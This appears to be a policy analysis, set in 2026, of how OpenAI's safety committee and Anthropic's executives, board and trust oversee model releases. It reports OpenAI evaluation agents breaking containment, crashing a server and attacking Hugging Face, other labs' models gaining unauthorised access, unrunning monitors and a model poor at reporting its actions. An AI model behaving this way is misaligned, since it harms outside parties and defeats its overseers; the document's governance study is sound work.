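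The committee has more technical knowledge than the board of 2023, whose members could not agree on a safety specialist. Kolter and Christiano can question test results themselves. The committee's scope is also wider than that of the Preparedness Framework, which covers only the most severe harms. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots' effects on mental health. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the restructuring.

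Critics doubt that the committee will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later testified that the committee had formally requested two delays, which weakens that argument, but he gave no details to show how much the delays achieved.

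The criticism about resources has more support. In November 2025, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, said he was "cautiously optimistic", provided the committee could hire staff. Ten months later, he and his co-authors at Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The agreements entitle the Foundation to help from the PBC, but any employees it lent would still have their careers at the PBC.

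The group also objects to a financial incentive that might lead the Foundation's directors to favour speed. The Foundation will receive additional PBC shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The mission-only rule forbids SSC members from giving weight to that gain, but it would be hard to prove in court that they had.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could still reduce that risk significantly, and he said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He wants outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet judge the committee this way, as they can a released model, because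 its mandate and its reasons for delaying a model remain private.

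## What OpenAI's committee did in 2026

In May 2026 the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) testified that the committee had delayed some models. Over the following months, OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company during a test, and OpenAI released Astra, its first model with Critical cyber capability. OpenAI has disclosed little about the committee's part in either event. Much of the public information comes from a September 2026 report by Not For Private Gain, whose authors work at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and at Encode. They criticize OpenAI's restructuring as "a major loss for the public", so the transcripts and company documents they cite are stronger evidence than their own judgments.

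### Kolter's testimony

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom that he said the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models". According to the transcript, he added that the committee had often asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed models. He also said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

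This testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC affects releases, because Kolter gave it under oath and Musk's lawyers could challenge it. But he chairs the committee he was describing, and he did not name the models or say why the committee wanted them delayed, or for how long. A delay might have lasted two days to repeat a test or two months to add a safeguard. The transcript quotes him as saying "sort of formally requested". The "sort of" may be only a habit of speech, but it leaves some doubt about whether the committee voted.

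The dates of the two requests are also missing. The requests could have come at any time in the 20 months between September 2024, when the SSC took its present form, and the trial. Neither can explain the delays to Astra in August, which came after he testified. It is also unclear whether the committee examined GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February. A watchdog accused OpenAI of breaching California's AI safety law with that release, which OpenAI disputes.

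Kolter also did not say what kind of harm the committee had in mind. According to Fortune (2025), its remit includes systems that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, as well as chatbots' effects on mental health.

Executives may not have pushed back because they accept the committee's authority, or because the committee has asked only for delays that did the company little harm. The informal delays are even harder to assess. Directors can slow a release by requesting more data, without a vote or an open disagreement with executives, but this may leave no formal decision that anyone could later count or question.

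### The Hugging Face incident

The SSC's hold power depends on warnings reaching directors in time, and the July attack on Hugging Face tested whether they would. Warning signs had been building inside OpenAI for two months. The timeline below draws on Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, which relies on OpenAI's reports and press coverage.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart begin exchanging messages | A team notices in May but does not understand the significance |
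| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to the evaluation | They advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server | Staff repair it and resume cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| Between 7 and 16 July | Agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend | OpenAI takes about a week to realise that its models are responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, which it has also reported to the police | OpenAI makes the connection only after this disclosure |
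| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models carried out the attack | It says that the SSC will oversee its investigation |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report | The research groups METR and Redwood Research publish an independent investigation |

OpenAI made its announcement ten weeks after the agents' first messages and more than three weeks after the incident responders gave their advice. The warning had reached those responders, but no public evidence shows how much further up it went. Days before the attack, OpenAI's head of safety systems had announced that he was leaving, which may have made it less clear who should take such a warning to the directors.

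Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier containment failures. The committee's first publicly known role was overseeing the investigation, after the harm had occurred, though executives may have briefed it privately before then.

A report to the committee in May might have changed nothing, since the staff who saw the messages misunderstood them and would have passed on their mistake. The best opportunity to intervene came between 4 and 7 July, after the agents had crashed a server and OpenAI had to decide whether a repair was enough to restart the tests. The SSC oversees the development of models as well as their release, so it could have asked for a longer pause if it had known about the decision.

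Kolter's testimony concerned delays to models awaiting a final review, but these models attacked real systems while OpenAI was still testing them. A review just before release would have come too late. To catch this kind of problem, the committee would need reports on serious incidents during testing, even when no release was near.

Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, citing the responders' advice and an employee's admission that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI has also acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, were not running on these evaluations. These facts are strong evidence of poor monitoring and judgement. The group also suggests that OpenAI may have broken its duty to consider only its mission in safety decisions, but the evidence for this is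 weaker because it does not show why staff let the tests continue. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but the group considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

OpenAI has since changed how staff escalate warnings. In June, the responders let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most urgent alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI now expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

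Staff handle the last step of the new procedure, and OpenAI does not describe a point at which an alert must go to the SSC. Part-time directors could hardly answer alerts within half an hour, but they could receive a prompt report of every pause and of every case in which staff decided that no pause was needed.

### The release of Astra

OpenAI prepared Astra for release while dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra had no part. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

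The 7 August finding that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra led to further restrictions. The company paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of these projects were still paused. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

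These measures show that OpenAI was willing to slow down even at some disadvantage to itself, but not who insisted on it. OpenAI wrote throughout that "we" had paused or delayed the work, and "we" could mean executives acting alone or at the SSC's request.

OpenAI was setting these safeguards while its Preparedness Framework still lacked standards for a Critical model. On 18 August it wrote that a revised framework would bring together the new safeguards across training and deployment. Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI some credit for recognising the gap but objects that it acted only after a serious incident. OpenAI's staff were designing the safeguards while also deciding what would count as enough, which made oversight difficult in practice.

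Some of the new requirements applied before outside customers could use the model. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely, and its first internal use as a coding agent was restricted. Staff could stop a piece of work if the monitors flagged it. These checks gave OpenAI experience with the model before release and could have given the SSC evidence from real use as well as tests.

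On 1 September, OpenAI announced its conclusion that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", which is the standard in the Preparedness Framework. This is the clearest first-hand statement that anyone had cleared the model, but it came from the company, not the committee. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership makes such decisions and the SSC oversees them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* quotes two people responsible for safety at the company, Amelia Glaese and Saachi Jain, but no member of the committee.

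OpenAI's announcements of 7 and 18 August did not mention the SSC, and neither did the September announcement or the release-day safety overview. Kolter had testified that the committee carried out a "final review" of models, so it probably reviewed Astra too. But the announcements do not show whether it voted to approve the release, set conditions or raised no objection.

OpenAI said more about a review by the US government. Altman confirmed in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had examined Astra under a voluntary arrangement before its release. The government's framework can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days, but the White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders do not know what standard the officials applied.

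At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports Jain's explanation that the update was less prone to laziness than its predecessor, but not good enough at staying within the limits of its task or telling users what it had done.

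This is a clearer example of a stopped release than either of the delays Kolter described, because the public knows which model was stopped and why. ITPro's account does not mention the SSC, which may not have been involved, since executives can withhold a model themselves. If they did so here, the company's ordinary process worked without the directors stepping in. ITPro adds that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, which the committee would have good reason to ask about after the events of July.

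### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates frontier models.

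CAISI's work creates a conflict of interest for Christiano, because without a recusal he could help the government assess a model that he also oversees as a director. According to the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself, as a government adviser, from all matters related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. The recusal covers only his government work, so it does not exclude him from any of the SSC's decisions about OpenAI.

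Christiano is the second director, after Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. He will attend meetings of the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom OpenAI added as directors in July, joined both boards. Each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

Christiano joined because of the risk of losing control of AI, which he put at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He described these figures as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. His first reason for concern is that AI may soon automate AI research, which could take anywhere from several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers. He thinks that within six months of full automation, the field could make more progress in algorithms than it has since the transformer, the design behind today's language models,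 was invented nearly a decade ago.

Christiano's second reason is that developers train AI agents by rewarding them for high scores, which he fears could teach them to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He considers recent incidents evidence that the danger is more than theoretical. He argues that developers can reduce it by strengthening safeguards, slowing development when necessary and sharing evidence about the risks.

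Both of these dangers could arise inside a company before it releases anything. A committee member who holds these views will probably pay close attention to training and internal use, where the Hugging Face incident began. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other SSC members took these issues. He joined too late to influence Astra's release, and he has only one vote.

### Staff for part-time directors

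The SSC consists entirely of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain complains that they appear to have no staff to help them oversee the PBC. OpenAI does employ people who work on safety, but they work for the company that the committee oversees. Kolter testified that there were about 200 of them, on teams that build safeguards, run evaluations, align models, write rules for model behaviour and investigate problems.

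The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The group found that the Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but none for oversight. The Foundation also had no chief executive. The group describes OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the PBC's duty to support the Foundation. However, OpenAI could have lent the committee analysts without announcing it. The group wants the company to publish figures for the committee's funding and staff, and to describe the committee's access to OpenAI's technology.

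The complaint is persuasive even if the SSC's members are highly qualified. Kolter and Christiano can understand a difficult test result, but they would still need time to find it among thousands of pages of logs and reports. An analyst working for the committee could keep a list of incidents and compare it with what executives had reported. An analyst with access to the records from 27 June might have asked why the responders had let the evaluation continue.

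The reported break-up of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies, makes independent support more important. In May, Kolter had listed the team among the company's separate safety groups. After the report, TNW concluded that no single team now had an overall view of the most serious risks, though it later acknowledged it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. In both accounts, research leaders for different subjects prepare much of the evidence, and the committee depends on whoever combines it.

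### The letter from three dismissed researchers

In October, the SSC received a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before. The letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, was also addressed to the company's Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts.

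The letter does not accuse OpenAI of dismissing them for raising safety concerns, and it does not quote the company's reasons. Instead it answers several accusations that the three believed were circulating:

- All three deny giving The Information the story about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. They say that the article damaged their own work on the issue.
- Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies on sharing information, which the company was still developing at the time.
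- Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept his managers informed and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work.
- Jasmine Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruitment. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. When she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

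The letter gives only one side of an employment dispute, so it cannot establish whether OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them. It is more useful as evidence of how information reaches directors. Balesni writes that he discussed his project with board members while he worked at OpenAI, so at least some safety staff could speak to directors. If employees now believe that contact with outsiders could get them dismissed, they may also become more cautious about what they tell the board. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with independent organisations, and to circulate their letter within the company.

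The dismissals also removed people whose knowledge was relevant to the SSC's work. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation, which the committee was supposed to oversee. Korbak had also studied why models such as Astra had become harder to monitor. The letter recommends that OpenAI and its competitors stop making changes that further reduce monitorability while they rely on monitoring for safety. The SSC could make this a condition of future releases, although OpenAI might then have to give up a more capable or cheaper model.

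The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. This could partly compensate for the committee's lack of staff, because evaluators inside the company could give directors a second account of a model or an incident. To help the SSC, the evaluators would need to be able to report to it directly, without first getting approval from the executives whose work they were checking.

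### The first mission report

The restructuring agreements require the PBC to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards OpenAI's mission. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due about a year later. OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026, when Not For Private Gain listed subjects for the report to cover.

Several of them concern the SSC. The group asked when the committee had delayed releases, what OpenAI had told it before the Hugging Face attack and what it had done in response. It also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and whether its contractual rights would survive a stock market listing, which the company reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner.

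OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing technical secrets. For each delay, it could publish the month, the general kind of risk and what changed before release. But the agreements make the PBC responsible for the report, so executives may write the public account of how the committee oversees them. A separate statement from the SSC would let readers compare the two accounts.

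## Anthropic: executive decisions, a board committee and a separate trust

Anthropic develops the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who oversees the company's safety framework, judge the evidence on risk and decide whether to release a model. The framework does not require them to tell the board until after they have decided. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose role appears to be oversight rather than approval. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects most of the directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

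### The approval procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's frontier safety framework, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Its central document is the Risk Report. This covers what the models can do, how they could cause a catastrophe and how well the safeguards work, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Each report goes through four steps:

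1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report with this feedback. They make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate, and on any plans for development or release that depend on it.
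4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the LTBT.

Directors therefore see the staff's objections as well as the executives' conclusion, without having to ask for the papers as Helen Toner did at OpenAI. But they receive the objections after the executives have decided.

The policy does not cover disagreements between the chief executive and the RSO. Since both must approve the report, either can presumably block it. However, the RSO is an employee, and the policy gives the post no special protection against dismissal.

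The RSO also approves individual development and release decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, interprets its wording and receives reports of possible breaches. This gives one person a lot of power, which the policy limits in some ways. Employees can report a breach to an executive who does not work under the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, the people who can receive it must include at least one director. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, so directors regularly hear about problems without having to know what to ask. It also gets prompt notice of any reports that prove correct and involve a material safety risk.

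At least 200 employees must receive the complete Risk Report. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the minimum is just under 4% of them. Other staff with regular clearance get a version with few redactions. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the procedure, but not whether its decisions were right.

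### When rivals' models are part of the argument

A different rule applies when what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. In that case, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's own models add relatively little risk, given the risks that other developers' models unavoidably create. For example, if a rival already sold a model that could help a small team make a biological weapon, Anthropic might argue that releasing a model with the same ability would hardly increase the danger.

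The report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. It must also describe any benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

There is good reason to be stricter here, because every developer can make this argument at the same time by pointing to the others' models, and executives who fear falling behind will find it attractive. OpenAI's similar exception for competitors' models does not require a vote by directors, whereas Anthropic's executives need approval from both the board and the trust.

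Executives could avoid the exception fairly easily, because the policy does not define a "major role" and the RSO decides how to interpret it. They could conclude that rivals' models were only a minor consideration and approve the report themselves. Directors and trustees who read the finished report could object that risks from rivals' models did play a major role, but the release might already have happened. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026), a technical expert on an international AI standards committee, thinks investors should ask who makes sure that Anthropic obtains the required approvals before it proceeds.

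Rivals' behaviour also explains why executives now have so much discretion. Earlier versions of the policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 on the grounds that a developer that stopped alone would leave the field to less careful ones. Without a fixed rule about when to stop, more depends on the judgement of whoever decides. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the old commitment already had an escape clause in a footnote, but they were still concerned because they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

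### From individual models to a calendar

Under the versions in force from October 2024 to February 2026, the chief executive and the RSO had to share a decision to deploy a model, and the report behind it, with the board and the LTBT before deployment. Neither body had a vote, but both could question the executives before the model was released. Version 3.4 instead requires prompt notice after the executives approve a Risk Report, but does not require that notice to come before a release.

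The timing of the reports has also changed. The 2024 version introduced Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, which concerned particular models. A full assessment was due when effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, had grown fourfold, or when six months' worth of improvements made after training had accumulated. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than one for each release. The report covers all its public models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already reported on.

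A model can therefore be released up to seven months before a report covers it. The policy lets Anthropic publish a report up to 30 days after the date it describes, so a report published on 1 March may describe the situation on 30 January and omit a model released on 31 January. The next report could come as late as 1 September.

Anthropic closes part of this gap by publishing a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It has 30 days to publish one for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy does not require the board or the LTBT to see these analyses before a release. However, the LTBT receives regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards, which could cover a model that is nearly ready for release.

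Reporting on a fixed schedule has some advantages over reporting at each launch. No product release is waiting on the report, so its writers may be under less pressure to reach a convenient answer. Directors also see the combined risk from all the models. But the interval between reports has to be long enough for good work. Anthropic (2026) admits that one round of tests under its first policy finished three days after a three-month deadline, and that the extra time improved the results. It later found that the deadline had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing.

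The board has kept its authority over the policy itself. It formally approved the first version in 2023, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, and any change needs its approval after consultation with the LTBT. If Anthropic followed this rule, the board approved five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Directors could restore their right to advance notice by approving a change to the policy, although under the policy the chief executive and the RSO propose changes.

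In 2024 an Anthropic employee wrote in an online discussion that the board signs off on major deployments, although the written policy gave that decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The employee may have been describing an informal practice, or may have used "signs off" loosely to mean that directors saw the reports. A reply disputed the board's independence, which would limit the value of its consent even if the employee was right. These informal comments are weak evidence of what the board did. The trust had not yet appointed most of the directors then. Its appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, according to Anthropic's announcement.

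### How shareholders and the trust choose directors

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Before the sale it had to explain to investors who would control the company, and it did so in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with US regulators on 26 October. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News explains how the seven board seats are divided:

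- The LTBT elects three directors by itself.
- Shareholders elect three. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes, so they can decide the result if they act together.
- The LTBT nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that person.

The founders are likely to control the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister, will sit on it, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

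Anthropic's statement that the trust elects a majority of the board is therefore correct but incomplete. When all seven directors are present, a decision needs four votes. The trust can replace only three directors without anyone's agreement, so to overrule the chief executive on a release, it would also need the support of the seventh director or of one the shareholders elected.

The founders vote through Founder LLC, which holds a single special share. A majority of the seven founders decides how to use it, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. If fewer than three of them remain in the LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share ceases to exist, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. From then on, directors would serve staggered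 three-year terms.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no rule like OpenAI's that directors consider only the mission when making safety decisions. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An Anthropic director may therefore count lost revenue as a reason against delaying a model, as long as the director weighs it against the danger.

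### The safety and risk committee

The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. According to Sharma's summary of the registration statement, the committee's mandate is to help oversee the safety and security of models. Anthropic makes release decisions case by case, after the Frontier Red Team, a staff group, has analysed whether a model could help cyberattackers. Depending on the results, the company may delay a release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. Sharma attributes these decisions to the company and does not mention any power for the committee to stop a release.

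Even without such a power, the committee could question executives and take its concerns to the full board, which can order a delay regardless of the roles the Responsible Scaling Policy gives the chief executive and the RSO. But the committee would have to learn of the problem in time, and the policy does not mention the committee or provide for separate reports to it.

Because the committee has only two members, Delaware's default rules would require both to attend for a vote to count, and both to agree. Either member could therefore block a release if the committee had to approve releases, or prevent a halt if it had only the power to halt them. A third director would allow the committee to meet when one member was away and to reach a decision when two disagreed.

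Narasimhan runs a company whose products must pass safety trials before they reach patients, so he has useful experience for judging whether evidence is good enough. Neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, whereas two members of OpenAI's committee can examine technical results themselves. Anthropic's committee will probably need outside experts or its own analysts to challenge what the company's specialists tell it.

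### What the trust can and cannot do

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026 and Stubbs in October. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026, was an early trustee.

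When Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. That check is mostly indirect. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* finds the same limit in the 2026 filing. If the trust objected to a release, it would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and the board would then have to act against the executives. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trustees might not be able to remove a majority of the directors.

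Since April 2026 the trust has been able to require an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers receive the report with hardly any redactions. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they say whether they disagree with its main conclusions. The trust can ask for a public or private review.

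A release can go ahead during the review. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the RSO have normally made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may later require this. Trustees would then have an independent opinion when they voted on a report that relied on rivals' risks.

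An outside review is compulsory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has led to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that the omissions are too great, so the executives cannot prevent a review by denying that they are. The executives have more influence over whether the model counts as highly capable.

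According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the outside research group METR questioned the methods in one of Anthropic's Risk Reports but agreed that the risk was low.

Critics have long doubted that the trust could use its powers against determined shareholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that a trust agreement could easily, even unintentionally, leave the trustees without real power. Anthropic has since filed the agreement with regulators, which partly answers the complaint about secrecy. But thezvi concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

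Few outside shareholders will be able to enforce the agreement in court. Sharma explains that an investor or group must have held at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year and keep that share throughout the lawsuit. Reuters expected Anthropic to be worth $1.5 trillion, so hardly any investor could afford this. The voting trustees, the company and the founders' LLC have separate rights to enforce the agreement. If the founders and the company broke it, the trustees would probably have to bring the case.

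The trust looks to thezvi like a body for general good governance, not for AI safety. The appointments of Bernanke and Stubbs fit that description, since neither became known for work in AI. Trustees with broad experience may still be good at choosing independent directors, which is their main task. They would need more technical help to decide when to ask for a review and what the reviewers should look for.

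### Executive decisions or board approval

Anthropic's arrangement has practical advantages. The chief executive and the RSO can question the people who ran the tests and decide without waiting for a meeting. Between February 2026 and its registration in October, the company updated Claude Opus 4.6 four times, to versions 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. Putting each update to a board vote would have meant a vote about every two months, without counting other models. If a release goes badly, everyone also knows which two people approved it, whereas after a vote by seven directors, each director can blame the others.

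Williams and Freund, writing on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggest as a compromise that Anthropic could commit to board approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability. They think this would make the company more accountable with relatively little burden. Executives would keep control of routine updates, and directors would spend their time on the few models that could do the most damage.

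The proposal does not specify the capability level at which the board should be involved. Anthropic's "highly capable" threshold would involve the board late, because AI systems might by then be doing much of the analysis in the risk assessments. Anthropic's rule on separate analyses already sets a lower threshold, which applies when a model is significantly more capable than those the company has analysed. Using that threshold would involve the board more often, but not for every minor update.

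Executives would still have an incentive to decide that a model fell below the line. Williams and Freund describe the same problem in the old policy, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one meant expensive safeguards or a pause. The evidence is unclear enough to allow this. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. A requirement for board approval would work better if the safety and risk committee, or an outside reviewer, could also decide that a model had crossed the line.

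Directors would have less expertise than the executives and would read reports by the same staff, so they might approve almost everything. They could still improve a decision by making executives explain it before the release. Sharma wants companies to record, before a model is released, who overrode a pause and why, so that the chief executive cannot "proceed first and explain later". The executives' knowledge is a good reason to let them decide quickly, but not to tell directors only afterwards. Anthropic's rules required advance notice until February 2026, and giving it again would take far less time than holding a vote.

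### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was slowing down. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

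Amodei said that no security incident or specific concern had caused the delay. Anthropic had raised the standards it had to meet before training its next generation of models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Some of these employees will have come from work on new capabilities, so the decision took staff away from that work as well as delaying the model by six weeks.

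It is unclear who made these decisions. Amodei wrote that "we" had made them. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, credits him and the company. Neither it nor Mathur's article mentions the board, its committee or the trust. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require a vote by any of them, and since April it has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause development or release whenever it thinks this appropriate. Dario and Daniela Amodei are both directors, so at least two board members presumably knew beforehand. A newly listed company would probably also tell its other directors before an announcement that could move the share price, but that would not mean they had approved it.

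The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's executives will sometimes hold back a model at a cost to the company. A month earlier, thezvi had concluded from the registration statement that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. The delay is weaker evidence about the board, because directors do not need to restrain an executive who already wants to wait.

The company could also afford to wait. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its share sale raised $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed. A delay would be harder in a worse year, because Anthropic has committed to around $450 billion of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of these contracts. Sharma recommends that boards ask the finance chief what a 90-day delay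 would cost before they approve a launch, so that they know whether the company could afford one.

Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The safety and risk committee could review that progress before training starts, and Anthropic could publish whether the committee had done so. If the company has missed its own standards by then, the directors will have to decide whether to leave the choice to Amodei and the RSO.

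## What other developers publish and what the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about their release decisions than most developers do. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the twelve published by then. Most set conditions for releasing a model, but far fewer describe a committee of managers or directors that checks whether a model meets those conditions.

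### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They graded Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The study left out six companies, including the French developer Mistral, that had made the same promise but published nothing, as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had neither promised nor published anything.

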